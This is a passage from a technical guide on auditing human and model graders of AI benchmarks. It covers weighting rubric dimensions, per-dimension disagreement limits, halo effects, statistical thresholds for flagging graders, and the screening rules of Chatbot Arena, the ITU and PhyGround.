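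### Dividing by the panel average

Even careful graders disagree more on some dimensions than on others. One correction is to divide each grader's peer MAE on a dimension by the panel's average for that dimension, so that 1 means typical disagreement. In the example, the panel averages are 1.04 for accuracy and 0.16 for clarity.

C (1.21) and B (1.12) now perversely rank above E (1.11) and D (0.89), although B and C each gave just one clarity score that differed from the others, by one point. The weights are supposedly equal, but dividing by 0.16 instead of 1.04 makes each point of disagreement on clarity, where the graders nearly always agree, count 6.5 times as much as a point on accuracy. Even if the team then weights accuracy three to one, C still ranks slightly above D, at 1.04 against 1.02.

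Measuring disagreement in standard deviations can have the same effect. *LOVE* (2025), a benchmark of AI-generated videos, counts how often a rater's score is more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean for that item. In the example, B's clarity score for answer 2 is 2.0 standard deviations from the panel mean, although it is only one point from the other four scores. E's accuracy score for the same answer is at least two points from every other grader's, but only 1.8 standard deviations from the mean. LOVE uses 15 raters, which reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

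Dividing a grader's disagreement on a dimension by the typical disagreement on that dimension shows whether the grader is unusual there, which is useful when the auditor looks at the dimension alone. The ratio does not show whether the disagreement matters, so it should not go into a composite score. If the auditor only needs to make different scales comparable, they can divide by the scale's range, which does not depend on the scores the graders gave.

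### Where the weights come from

The easiest source of weights to use is the benchmark's own scoring rule. The physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria assigned each one between -10 and 10 points, with negative points for undesirable behaviour. A response's score is the points it earned divided by the maximum it could have earned.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree of weights instead. The benchmark tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine learning papers, and its rubrics contain 8,316 requirements that a grader marks as passed or failed. Each requirement is a leaf of the tree. Every branch and leaf has a weight relative to its siblings, and a branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. If a leaf has a quarter of the weight within its branch, and that branch has half of the total weight, the leaf counts for an eighth of the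 final score. The weights reflect how important each part is to the paper, which may differ from how hard it is to implement.

Scoring weights have a useful property in an audit. On any answer, the gap between two graders' total scores is never larger than the weighted average of their gaps on the separate dimensions:

$$\left|\frac{\sum_d w_d\,(x_{jd}-x_{kd})}{\sum_d w_d}\right| \;\leq\; \frac{\sum_d w_d\,|x_{jd}-x_{kd}|}{\sum_d w_d}$$

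Here $x_{jd}$ and $x_{kd}$ are the scores that graders $j$ and $k$ gave the answer on dimension $d$. If everyone scores every dimension, a composite of 0.5 means the grader's total scores differ from the peers' by at most 0.5 on average, and possibly by much less. With equal weights, a grader who is one point too strict on accuracy and one point too lenient on clarity gives the right totals but has a composite of about 1. These errors do little harm if the benchmark publishes only totals, but a lot if it publishes results for each dimension.

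An auditor who weights disagreement by a rubric's point values has to use their absolute values if the rubric includes penalties. Otherwise, disagreeing with the other graders about a harmful statement would lower a grader's composite disagreement score.

Neither benchmark used its scoring weights to check graders. OpenAI compared HealthBench's model grader with physicians using F1, which treats verdicts on ten-point and one-point criteria alike. Hisada and colleagues used the same kind of measure on 52 of HealthBench's public cases. Their English-language graders scored about 0.67 against the physicians, who scored 0.73 against one another.

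For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues built a separate test of model graders from five partial replications that people had graded. They measured each grader's accuracy, precision, recall and F1 on the individual pass-or-fail requirements. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83 at $66 per paper, and o1 reached 0.84 at $830. These figures do not show whether a grader's mistakes fell on requirements worth a tenth of the score or a thousandth, so two graders with the same F1 could distort the final scores by very different amounts.

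Other published audits rarely weight dimensions either. *PanCanBench* (2026), a pancreatic cancer benchmark, awards and deducts points but uses unweighted kappa and F1 to compare GPT-5 with two oncology fellows on 424 criteria. *PhyGround* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether generated videos obey physical laws, averages peer MAE over every pair of scores for the same video and dimension.

Averaging like this still weights each dimension by how often it comes up, regardless of its importance. PhyGround's graders score every video on three general dimensions and on whichever physical laws apply. Across its 250 prompts, collision applies 162 times and reflection 17 times. If a grader sees a typical mix of videos, collision therefore counts for nearly ten times as much as reflection.

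For teams that do want importance weights, asking for numbers directly may not work well. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared ways of weighting rubric criteria in *Not All Criteria Matter*, using six sets of paired answers with known preferences. When a language model assigned all the weights at once, the results were only slightly better than equal weights on four sets and slightly worse on two.

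The researchers had more success when they showed the model two criteria at a time, in both orders, asked which was more important, and converted the choices into weights. If accuracy beats both clarity and tone, clarity ties with tone, and each win counts as a 3:1 ratio, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the choices contradict one another, they ask the model to reconsider. The method beat equal weights on every set, but the largest gain was only from 72.0% to 76.2% of pairs ranked correctly, and the researchers had tuned two settings for each set. The experiment used the weights to score answers, so it is only indirect evidence about weights for auditing graders.

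#### Weighting by harm

Scoring weights are based on what makes an answer good, so they may not suit an audit, where the consequences of a wrong score matter. A medical benchmark might give equal points for correct dosage and clear explanation, but a grader who overlooks dangerous doses could make an unsafe model look safe. The benchmark's team therefore has reason to weight dosage more heavily in its audit than in its scores.

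Harm weights are only as reliable as the severity judgments behind them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of graders for AI-written clinical notes, had two models from the same family rate the severity of 171 test cases. They gave the same rating 66% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.18. Two models from different families, given definitions, worked examples and a step-by-step procedure, reached a kappa of 0.66 on 683 cases. The models and cases also changed, so the guidance may not explain all of the improvement. Even with the guidance, one clinician's ratings tended to be less severe than the rubric's and another's more severe. A team should therefore have several experts set harm weights and check whether plausible changes to the weights would alter which graders it flags.

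Auditors can also use potential harm to decide what to examine. *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on nasopharyngeal cancer care, had physicians check a model grader on criteria chosen partly for their relevance to safety. The sample also included cases with strong disagreement between graders or large gaps in scores, and some that the researchers expected to be clear. Choosing criteria this way provides more evidence where mistakes are dangerous, without requiring anyone to set exact weights, such as counting dosage five times as much as tone. However, it deliberately overrepresents difficult cases, so the overall disagreement rate will not be typical of the benchmark.

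#### Weighting by reliability

A team might also give less weight to dimensions on which graders tend to agree less. In a pilot for *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), another video benchmark, six students rated 50 videos, with three ratings per video. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.64 for the action in the video and 0.54 for its physics, and the students disagreed most about videos that broke physical laws. Disagreement about physics is therefore weaker evidence against a student than disagreement about action. But the benchmark is meant to measure physics, so giving that dimension less weight would make the audit more likely to miss the errors that matter most.

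Weighting dimensions by reliability can also understate the disagreement of the grader who made a dimension unreliable. In the five-grader example, alpha is 0.30 for accuracy and 0.68 for clarity. Using these values as weights puts C (0.45) above D (0.43), much as dividing by the panel average did. Alpha for accuracy is low mainly because of E, so E's erratic scores would reduce the weight of the dimension on which they appear. It is better to tolerate more disagreement on an unreliable dimension than to give it less weight. The rubric's scoring weights are the best default because they connect disagreement to the published result, and a team can raise the weights of dimensions where errors are dangerous if it has grounds to.

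### Separate limits for each dimension

The more dimensions a composite includes, the more easily it hides a failure on one of them. Suppose a grader has a peer MAE of $M$ on one of $K$ equally weighted dimensions and $m$ on all the others. The composite is

$$m + \frac{M-m}{K}$$

With ten equally weighted dimensions, a grader who differs from the peers by 2.0 points on accuracy and 0.3 on everything else has a composite of 0.47. A grader who differs by an unremarkable 0.5 on every dimension has a composite of 0.50 and looks worse. Tripling the weight of accuracy raises the first grader's composite only to 0.73.

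The alternative is to set a limit on disagreement for each dimension, with stricter limits for critical dimensions, and flag any grader who exceeds any of them. Good agreement on clarity then can't compensate for poor agreement on accuracy. In the five-grader example, limits of 1.0 for accuracy and 0.5 for clarity would flag only D and E. The accuracy limit is stricter despite being larger, because it is just below the panel average of 1.04, while the clarity limit is about three times the average of 0.16.

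*InvisibleBench* (2025), which tests AI systems that support caregivers, combines weighted dimension scores but automatically fails a model if certain conditions occur, whatever its total score. An auditor should separately count disagreements between graders about whether such a condition occurred, because averaging them with differences over tone would hide them.

*WorldReasonBench* (2026), a video benchmark, checks for disagreement separately on reasoning, consistency over time and appearance. It sends a video to more annotators if, on any of these dimensions, two ratings differ by more than one point or three ratings differ by more than two. The limits are the same for all three dimensions, regardless of their importance. After the extra ratings, the combined score had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74, higher than any single dimension's. A team that reported agreement only on the combined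 score would overstate how well its annotators agreed on the individual dimensions.

Measuring disagreement separately on each dimension also makes a problem easier to fix. In *VisJudge-Bench* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), three crowd workers scored each of 3,090 charts and dashboards on six dimensions. When the scores varied widely, software proposed fixes, such as correcting a bias on one dimension, and three experts chose, changed or rejected them. A composite measure would not have shown which dimension needed correcting.

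Each additional dimension with its own disagreement limit increases the chance of flagging a careful grader by accident. If each limit wrongly flags 2% of careful graders, limits on ten unrelated dimensions will flag about 18% of them at least once. A reasonable compromise is to set strict limits on the one or two dimensions where errors do the most harm, and rank graders by a composite disagreement score on the rest.

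### Halo

A composite treats disagreements on different dimensions as separate evidence, but the halo effect can spread one misjudgment across several dimensions. If a grader dislikes an answer's style and marks it down on five dimensions, the composite is as high as if the grader had made five independent misjudgments. Duplicate criteria can also cause one misjudgment to be counted more than once. Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) found duplicates in about a quarter of the rubrics they examined for *RIFT*, a classification of rubric faults. An auditor can group duplicates into one dimension so that they share a single weight.

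Halo can also go unnoticed when most answers are good at everything or bad at everything, because a grader who scores every dimension from one overall impression will still agree closely with careful peers. Answers with mixed qualities, such as a fluent response with the wrong facts, reveal the problem. Rao and Callison-Burch deliberately included conversations like this in their synthetic set. An auditor with an existing benchmark can select the answers on which the peers' mean scores for two dimensions differ widely, then calculate the grader's peer MAE on those answers alone.

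Another check is to subtract the peers' mean from each of the grader's scores and correlate the differences across dimensions. A strong correlation means that when the grader scores an answer higher than its peers do on accuracy, it tends to do the same on clarity. The result still needs a comparison group because people show halo too. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, no model grader showed more halo than the more halo-prone of two human raters once they all scored the same traits. PhyGround uses a cruder warning sign, identical scores on every dimension of a video, but such scores are sometimes correct because the video is uniformly good or bad.

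### Missing and inapplicable dimensions

Graders often cannot score every dimension. A video without liquid cannot be scored on fluid flow, and a short answer may contain no factual claims to check. InvisibleBench rescales its weights over the dimensions that apply to each scenario, and the same approach works in an audit. Both sums in the composite then cover only the dimensions on which the grader has been compared with a peer.

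Rescaling can make graders' composites impossible to compare. If E had scored only clarity, E's composite would be 0.10, the lowest on the panel. The auditor should therefore report how many comparisons each grader has on each dimension, and should not clear a grader with too few on a critical dimension.

Treating a missing score as a low one distorts an audit. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, counts a criterion as not met if the model grader's output is missing or unreadable. That is a cautious rule for scoring answers, but in an audit it would make a grader with formatting problems look severe. Autorubric lets a grader reply that it cannot assess a criterion, and the team running the evaluation chooses whether to skip the criterion, give it no credit or partial credit, or treat it as failed. Skipping it is the right choice for an audit.

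The auditor should still count missing scores. Hisada and colleagues excluded any candidate model grader if more than 1% of its outputs were unreadable after ten retries. A person who repeatedly marks accuracy as inapplicable while their peers score it disagrees with them about the rubric, and the auditor can't detect this by measuring the distance between scores.

### Separate scoring calls and rubric wording

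Some disagreement on a dimension comes from how the team asks for the score. A model grader can score all the dimensions in one request or each one in a separate request. Huynh and colleagues compared the two methods using Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings.

On yes-or-no questions about whether a response followed instructions, GPT-4o's agreement with people fell from 0.46 with separate requests to 0.17 with one combined request. Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 0.45 to 0.17. In the combined requests, the models heavily favoured "yes". The effect on essays was much smaller and not always in the same direction. When GPT-4o scored everything together for one set of essays, its agreement with people rose from 0.67 to 0.70 on content but fell from 0.63 to 0.60 on language.

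Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran a broader comparison with three newer low-cost models on nine sets of human judgments. Their main conclusions were the same whether the models read one criterion at a time or the whole rubric. One was that the models agreed with one another more than with the human labels on graded criteria. Scoring each criterion in a separate request is a sensible precaution against halo effects, but it doesn't guarantee better agreement.

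Changes to the rubric had similarly uneven effects. Huynh and colleagues gave the models extra context and three scored examples while keeping the requests separate. For word choice in one set of essays, GPT-4o's agreement with people rose from 0.45 to 0.55, while Llama's fell from 0.55 to 0.51. GPT-4o's agreement hardly changed on instruction following, where the examples came with different questions from the ones being scored.

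When the whole panel disagrees about one dimension, the team should check that dimension's wording before lowering its weight or flagging the graders furthest from the rest, because vague wording is common. Qi and colleagues found subjective terms with no stated standard in 53% of human-written rubrics and 87% of machine-generated ones. They found criteria that bundled several requirements in 26% and 60%, respectively. Model graders disagreed with human preferences more often when rubrics had more faults, but the correlation was weak, at 0.16.

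## Deciding when disagreement is enough to flag a grader

A grader can exceed a disagreement limit through bad luck. A grader who has scored only 20 shared answers may have drawn several on which careful people disagree. Before flagging anyone, an auditor needs to know how often chance alone would produce as much disagreement as was observed.

### How much disagreement chance can produce

The calculation starts from a usual rate of disagreement. On five-point scales, two graders often differ by more than one point in about 20% of comparisons. The figure was 21% among the three people who scored 300 outputs for *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where people rated how similar two model responses were, it ranged from 16% to 22% depending on the kind of similarity.

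The usual disagreement rate has to come from the same measure as the audit and a similar mix of answers. M-GATE's graders gave different scores 49% of the time, so a 20% baseline would be far too low for exact mismatches. Its sample also contained equal numbers of low, middling and high scores. In normal use, most scores would be high and the graders would probably agree more often.

If the usual rate is $p$ and a grader shares $n$ independent answers with a peer, the standard error of the observed rate is

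$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose the usual disagreement rate is 20% and a grader's observed rate is 35%. With 20 answers, the standard error is 8.9 percentage points, so the grader is about 1.7 standard errors above the usual rate. A sound grader would have a rate this high about 9% of the time. With 100 answers, the standard error is 4 points and the grader is 3.75 standard errors above, which would happen to a sound grader about once in 3,000 times.

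The formula assumes that comparisons are independent, but comparisons on the same answer are not. In the five-grader example, E's 20 comparisons come from only five answers, so one odd score, the 5 for answer 2, counts as four large gaps.

A safer method is to average the grader's distance from the peers on each answer and treat each average as one observation. E's averages are 0.50, 2.25, 1.50, 2.25 and 1.75. Their mean is E's peer MAE of 1.65, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 2.5. That interval includes D's peer MAE of 1.20, so even E, the obvious outlier, could plausibly have the same long-run peer MAE as D.

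When there is no simple formula for a statistic's confidence interval, an auditor can estimate the interval by resampling the answers. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), a study of model graders that judge images, did this for two groups of three people. The researchers drew answers at random with replacement, recalculated agreement, and repeated this 10,000 times. With 100 items per group, Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for several raters, was 0.65 for one group and 0.57 for the other. The 95% interval for the difference ran from -0.05 to 0.22, so the researchers treated the comparison as unresolved.

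### False flags on a large panel

An auditor who tests 50 sound graders at the 5% level will flag 2.5 of them on average and has a 92% chance of flagging at least one. Many auditors would then look for an explanation of a flagged grader's behaviour, and would probably find one even though the grader is sound.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many graders are bad. Suppose 50 of 1,000 graders are bad, and a test catches 80% of bad graders while wrongly flagging 5% of sound ones. On average, the test flags 40 bad graders and 47.5 sound ones, so only about 46% of its flags are correct. If 200 of the 1,000 were bad, 80% of its flags would be correct.

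One way to reduce false flags is to demand stronger evidence. Testing each grader at the 0.1% level cuts the expected number of false flags among 50 sound graders to 0.05, but it requires more shared answers. If $p_0$ is the usual rate and $p_1$ is the bad grader's true rate, the number needed is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

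Here $z_\alpha$ is 1.64 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 3.09 for 0.1%, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of catching the bad grader. With a usual rate of 20%, the formula gives these numbers of independent shared answers.

| Bad grader's true rate | Answers needed with 5% false alarms | Answers needed with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 | 31 |
| 35% | 50 | 120 |
| 25% | 420 | 1,020 |

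A small sample is enough to find a grader who disagrees with peers half the time. Finding one who is only slightly worse than usual takes more answers scored by multiple graders than most benchmarks have, and is rarely worth the effort.

Another way is to test flagged graders again on fresh answers. In the pool of 1,000, a second test with the same error rates would leave 32 bad graders and about 2.4 sound ones flagged, so 93% of the remaining flags would be correct. However, 18 of the 50 bad graders would be missed instead of 10. Retesting on the original answers would not help, because any chance disagreement that caused the first flag would still be in the data.

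Checking the same grader repeatedly as scores arrive raises the chance of wrongly flagging a sound one. With five checks at the 5% level, after equal batches of answers, that chance is about 14%. Dividing the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of planned checks prevents this increase but makes each check less sensitive.

### Fixed cut-offs, percentile rules and significance tests

A fixed cut-off flags every grader above a set figure, such as a peer MAE of 1.0. Graders can understand it, and it doesn't change when a colleague grades poorly for a week. But it doesn't account for sample size, so a grader with ten shared answers is much more likely to cross it by chance than one with 500. It also needs revising whenever the answers become harder or easier to grade.

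A percentile rule flags a fixed share of graders, such as the 10% with the most disagreement, no matter how many are careless. On a panel of 50, it flags five graders even if all 50 are careful, and if 15 are careless, it misses at least ten of them.

Percentile rules also pick out graders who have scored few answers. Suppose all 50 graders have a true disagreement rate of 20%, but half have scored 20 shared answers and half have scored 200. By chance, about five of the first group will have an observed rate of 30% or more, and almost certainly none of the second group will. The worst 10% will therefore consist almost entirely of graders with few answers. A percentile rule is still useful for planning, because a team that can review only five graders a month needs a way to choose them.

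A significance test accounts for sample size, but with enough data it flags differences too small to matter. A rate of 22% is 2.2 standard errors above a usual rate of 20% if the grader has 2,000 independent answers. Model graders can easily produce that many scores, and even careful people differ slightly in their true rates, so almost any grader will fail a test of exact equality given enough scores.

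The best rule is to set a limit on how much disagreement the team will accept, and flag a grader only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its disagreement rate is above that limit. Suppose the limit is 30% and a grader's observed rate is 35%. With 100 answers, the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 27%, so the team should collect more answers. With 400, the bound is about 31%, and the team can flag the grader.

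The team should not set the limit from the scores under audit, since it could then adjust the limit until it flagged the people it already suspected. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) similarly advises teams to tune model graders on data entirely separate from the human labels used to correct the graders' bias. An earlier grading round is a good source for the limit if the rubric and the type of answers haven't changed.

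### Tests on public voting sites

Some of the best-documented tests come from websites where anyone can vote. On Chatbot Arena, users type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described an early method for detecting anomalous users. The site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people at the time.

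The method compares each new vote with past votes on the same pair of models. Let $H'_i$ be the user's $i$th vote, coded 0 for the first model and 1 for the second, and let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of past votes on that pair. The p-value for the vote is

$$p_i = \frac{1 + \sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbf{1}[h \geq H'_i]}{|\mathcal{H}| + 1}$$

Suppose 9 of 99 past voters chose the second model. A new vote for the second model then has a p-value of (1 + 9)/100, or 0.10, while a new vote for the first model has a p-value of 1.

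Fisher's method then combines the p-values from the user's first $j$ votes into one number:

$$M_j = -2\sum_{i=1}^{j}\log p_i$$

If the user votes like everyone else, $M_j$ should rarely exceed a threshold from the chi-squared distribution with $2j$ degrees of freedom. The site checked each user at five points in their first 100 votes, chosen at random so that users couldn't behave well only when a check was due. It divided the permitted false-alarm rate, $\alpha$, by five to allow for the repeated checks.

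With $\alpha$ set at 0.1, the threshold after ten votes is 35.0. A user whose ten votes all have p-values of 0.10 reaches 46.1 and is flagged, while a user with five such votes and five ordinary ones reaches only 23.0 and is not.

Chiang and colleagues tried the method on 25 normal users and 25 whom they had identified as anomalous because their questions were meaningless or highly repetitive, such as asking "hi" 100 times. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the test flagged 14 users, 13 of them anomalous. It missed the other 12 anomalous users, mostly because they did not always behave abnormally.

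Chiang and colleagues report a true positive rate of about 90%, but this figure is the share of flags that were correct. The test caught only 52% of the anomalous users. The share of correct flags was high partly because half of the test group was anomalous. If 5% of users were anomalous and the error rates stayed the same, only about 41% of flags would be correct. That estimate is uncertain because the false-alarm rate is based on a single wrongly flagged user.

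The formula explains some of the misses. A vote for the first model always has a p-value of 1, even if nearly everyone prefers the second, so the test can only detect surprising votes for the second. The chi-squared threshold is also set for p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, which add 2 each to the total on average. In the example above, a typical voter adds only about 0.4 per vote, so a user must vote very oddly to reach the threshold.

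An auditor with a fixed set of answers should not copy the method directly. The method compares users' votes on the same two models even though the users asked different questions, so a user who specializes in a subject where the overall weaker model is better would look anomalous while voting correctly.

Ebert (2025), in *3D Arena*, used a simpler test on a site where people compare 3D objects generated from images. Ebert used a binomial test to check whether each user disagreed with the consensus more often than expected, and flagged the 31 users with a p-value below 0.00001. Among 8,096 users, that threshold would produce only about 0.08 false flags by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the 31.

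However, the median user had cast only eight votes. Suppose a typical user agrees with the consensus 70% of the time. A user who opposed it in all eight votes would have a p-value of about 0.00007, which is too high to be flagged. Even a user who always opposed it would not be flagged until the tenth vote. A user who voted at random would need about 140 votes to have an 80% chance of being flagged, but only 3.7% of users had cast more than 50.

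Ebert reports that 99.75% of users were authentic, but the counts give 99.62%. Both figures include every unflagged user, even the thousands who had cast too few votes to fail. The strict threshold for flagging users makes sense for a site that wants to exclude blatant manipulators without annoying other users. It would be too lenient for a benchmark with 20 graders, where one careless grader can affect a large share of the scores.

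### Screening rules for viewers of test video

Researchers who study video quality have screened graders for decades. In a typical experiment, a few dozen people watch clips compressed in different ways and score each from 1 to 5. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) publishes two rules for rejecting unreliable viewers in its recommendations BT.500 and P.910.

BT.500 is the rule mentioned earlier that counts a viewer's extreme scores. The limit for an extreme score is two standard deviations from the clip's mean if the kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variation comes from a few extreme values, is between 2 and 4. Otherwise it is $\sqrt{20}$ standard deviations. Let $P_i$ be the number of extreme high scores from viewer $i$, $Q_i$ the number of extreme low scores and $J$ the number of clips. The rule rejects the viewer if

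$$\frac{P_i + Q_i}{J} > 0.05 \quad\text{and}\quad \left|\frac{P_i - Q_i}{P_i + Q_i}\right| < 0.3$$

With 160 clips, a viewer needs at least nine extreme scores to meet the first condition. The second requires a mixture of high and low ones. A viewer with five high and four low scores is rejected, but a viewer with nine low scores and no high ones is not. The rule therefore removes erratic viewers but keeps those who are consistently severe.

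Under the P.910 rule, the researcher correlates each viewer's scores with the panel's mean scores, discards anyone whose correlation is below 0.75, recalculates the means without them, and repeats until everyone left is above the limit. On the accuracy scores in the five-grader example, E's correlation is -0.28 and everyone else's is above 0.9, so the rule discards E and keeps D. BT.500 could not reject either, because a panel of five is too small for any score to count as extreme.

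Real experiments can't show which rule works better, since nobody knows for certain which viewers were unreliable. *A Framework for Simulating Subjective Experiments* (Viola and Janowski, 2025) therefore uses artificial scores for 24 viewers and 160 clips. Each score was the clip's true quality plus the viewer's bias and random noise, rounded to a whole number. Viola and Janowski based the biases and noise on estimates for 423 viewers in real experiments, and also simulated a panel of unusually precise viewers. They created unreliable viewers by shuffling a viewer's scores among the clips.

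The correlation rule detected every fully shuffled viewer, even when they were a majority of the panel. The kurtosis rule was never completely reliable. On the precise panel, it caught a single shuffled viewer about 90% of the time, and once 17 of the 24 viewers were unreliable, it caught none of them. By then the scores for each clip covered the whole 1-to-5 scale, and the limits for an extreme score lay outside it. Both rules rarely rejected a normal viewer.

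Screening also improved the final scores. With ten shuffled viewers on a panel of otherwise typical ones, the root mean squared error of the mean scores against the true qualities was 0.52 points without screening, 0.27 with BT.500, and lower still with P.910. Even without screening, the mean scores correlated at 0.95 or higher with the true qualities, because random scores mostly pull every clip's mean towards the middle of the scale, which distorts the level of the scores much more than their order.

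The simulation is strong evidence for using correlation to find viewers whose scores are unrelated to the clips. It did not test viewers who avoid the ends of the scale or misread one instruction. The correlation rule could still work when most viewers were unreliable because their errors were random and largely cancelled out. If most viewers had made the same mistake, the rule might have rejected the careful viewers instead. Another ITU method keeps every viewer but corrects for bias and gives inconsistent viewers less weight.

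The limit of 0.75 also suits test videos better than benchmark answers. Researchers choose test videos that range from terrible to excellent, while many benchmark answers are of similar quality. In the example, B's clarity scores differ from the most common score on only one answer, by one point, yet B's correlation with the panel mean is 0.78. Excluding B's own scores from that mean lowers the correlation to 0.66, which is below the limit.

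Small samples make it more likely that a grader is flagged by chance. If a grader's true correlation is 0.85, its measured correlation has roughly a 20% chance of falling below 0.75 on 12 answers, and almost no chance on 160.

### PhyGround's four signals

*PhyGround*, the video benchmark published in May 2026, has one of the most detailed public accounts of removing graders. It recruited 459 people from universities, mostly students, who could earn optional course credit. After watching a short training module, each person scored about 13 randomly assigned videos from eight models on a scale from 1 to 5. Each of the 2,000 videos had at least two graders.

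The researchers looked for four signals of unreliable grading:

- **Constant scores.** A standard deviation of zero means that a person gave the same score on every dimension of every video. The researchers treated anything below 0.3 as nearly constant.
- **Copied scores.** Some people gave every dimension of a video the same score but varied the score between videos. The researchers considered someone's labels invalid if this happened on every video, and treated a rate of 75% or more as suspicious.
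- **High peer MAE.** The limit was 1.8 points, which the researchers describe as roughly twice the typical disagreement between two graders.
- **Unusual behaviour.** The website recorded how long people stayed on each page and whether they played the video. A median stay below 30 seconds counted as short, and one below 10 seconds as too short for a deliberate judgment. The researchers also looked for people who had never played a single video.

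The researchers did not remove anyone for high peer MAE alone, because an honest person may be stricter or more lenient than others. They also required a second sign, such as a very short stay, unplayed videos or a high rate of copied scores. They didn't rely on behaviour alone either, since some careful people work quickly and the play counter sometimes failed. Requiring both kinds of evidence makes it less likely that a sound grader is removed by mistake, provided that sound graders don't tend to trigger both at once.

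PhyGround calls the four signals independent, but the first two overlap. Anyone who gives every video a 3 on every dimension has both constant scores and copied scores. This overlap may explain an inconsistency in the paper, which says the researchers removed people only when several signals were abnormal, but also lists constant or nearly constant scoring as the largest source of removals, apparently without requiring further evidence.

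The peer MAE limit is very lenient. Grader E, with a peer MAE of 1.65, would pass despite ranking the answers almost backwards. A grader who picks scores at random might also pass. On a five-point scale, random scores are on average 1.2 points from a peer's 3, 1.4 points from a 2 or a 4, and 2.0 points from a 1 or a 5. If the peers use all five scores equally often, the random grader's expected peer MAE is 1.6. A grader who always gives a 3 is never more than two points from a peer and is usually much closer.

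A limit of 1.8 will therefore mostly catch graders who reverse the scale or are far too harsh or generous. PhyGround could tolerate this because its other signals were better suited to finding careless graders. A team that has only scores should set a lower limit. It can calculate how much random scores would disagree with the peers' actual scores, and set the limit well below that.

In total, the researchers removed 107 people, or 23.3%, leaving 352. The number of completed video ratings fell from 5,796 to 4,576, and 169 videos no longer had two graders.

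The researchers compared the models' average scores on the three general dimensions before and after removing graders. They also removed graders at random from the final panel, repeating each removal 200 times.

| Removal | Average change in a model's score | Largest change for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 0.0247 | 0.0290 |
| Random 30% | 0.0333 | 0.0375 |
| Quality control, 23.3% | 0.0585 | 0.1065 |

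Quality control changed the scores about twice as much as removing a similar share at random would have. The people it removed had therefore scored the models differently from those who stayed. Removing careless graders could produce this pattern, but so could removing a group of unusually strict experts, so the comparison can't show that the new scores are more accurate.

The changes were small relative to most of the differences between models. After quality control, the second- and third-place models were 0.18 points apart overall. The top two were 0.002 points apart, which is too close to establish which was better, regardless of which graders were on the panel.

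### How much overlap a decision needs

The number of shared answers limits every method above, and many benchmarks have very few. *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests whether models can rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, collected 4,270 human comparisons. Only 154 pairs of figures had more than one annotator, and annotators agreed on 59.1% of them. If these 154 comparisons are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the agreement rate is about 51% to 67%. This is a rough estimate for the whole panel and provides little information about any one annotator.

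A better design has every grader rate some of the same answers. For *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about intelligence reports, three analysts each rated a shared block of 100 items and about 50 items of their own. On the shared block, one analyst was systematically stricter, and every other rater, human or model, agreed with that analyst least. Without shared items, the same 450 or so ratings could have covered 450 items instead of 250.

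About 100 shared answers per grader is a sensible target for other reasons too. If the usual disagreement rate is 20%, 100 answers give a 94% chance of catching a grader whose true rate is 35%, with a false-alarm rate below 5%. With 20 answers, the chance falls to 40%. Omar and colleagues reached a similar number for their test of whether a model can replace a human grader. Models that passed with 300 answers often passed with around 100, provided each answer had at least three human scores. Their figure is for one decision about one model, so an auditor judging 50 people needs about 100 shared answers for each.

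Having three graders per answer matters because when there are only two and they disagree, you can't tell which one is unusual. Collecting more answers doesn't fully solve this if the same two graders are always paired. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated each rater's error pattern in SummEval, a set of news summaries scored by three experts and five crowd workers. With only one expert and one crowd worker, the two estimated patterns were barely distinguishable.

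For 50 graders with 100 shared answers each, the team needs 5,000 scores. It can give everyone the same 100 answers, or it can assign about 1,670 answers to three graders each and rotate the groups. Using the same answers removes differences in difficulty between graders and compares each grader with 49 peers. Rotation covers far more of the benchmark, but a grader's measured disagreement then depends partly on which peers they were grouped with. Starting with a small set of answers that everyone scores, then rotating, would expose serious misreadings early and leave most of the scores for covering more of the benchmark.

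The team should choose the shared answers at random. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends drawing items for human labelling at random within each condition, which for a benchmark could mean each model under test. Reusing answers on which the panel has already disagreed distorts the comparison. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) showed this by treating each human rater in turn as the judge under evaluation. On items selected because the panel disagreed, a human judge could appear to agree with the panel better than its members agreed with one another, because the selection picked out the panel's most scattered scores without regard to the judge's. A careless new grader could look acceptable for the same reason.

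An overall target of 100 answers can leave too little evidence on an important dimension. PhyGround's reflection law applies to so few prompts that a person who scored 13 videos would score it less than once on average, which is too little to identify a poor judge of reflections at any threshold. The team would have to assign extra videos with mirrors or water, or accept that it can't audit individuals on that dimension.

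Checking whether a grader has changed takes more data than judging the grader once, because both measurements contain sampling error. Detecting a fall from 35% to 20% after a training session, with 80% power at the 5% level, takes about 110 shared answers before the session and another 110 after. *It's Not What the Image Shows* similarly notes that a sample of 50 to 100 items may be enough to decide whether a model grader can replace a person, but has little power to detect whether that decision would change under different conditions.

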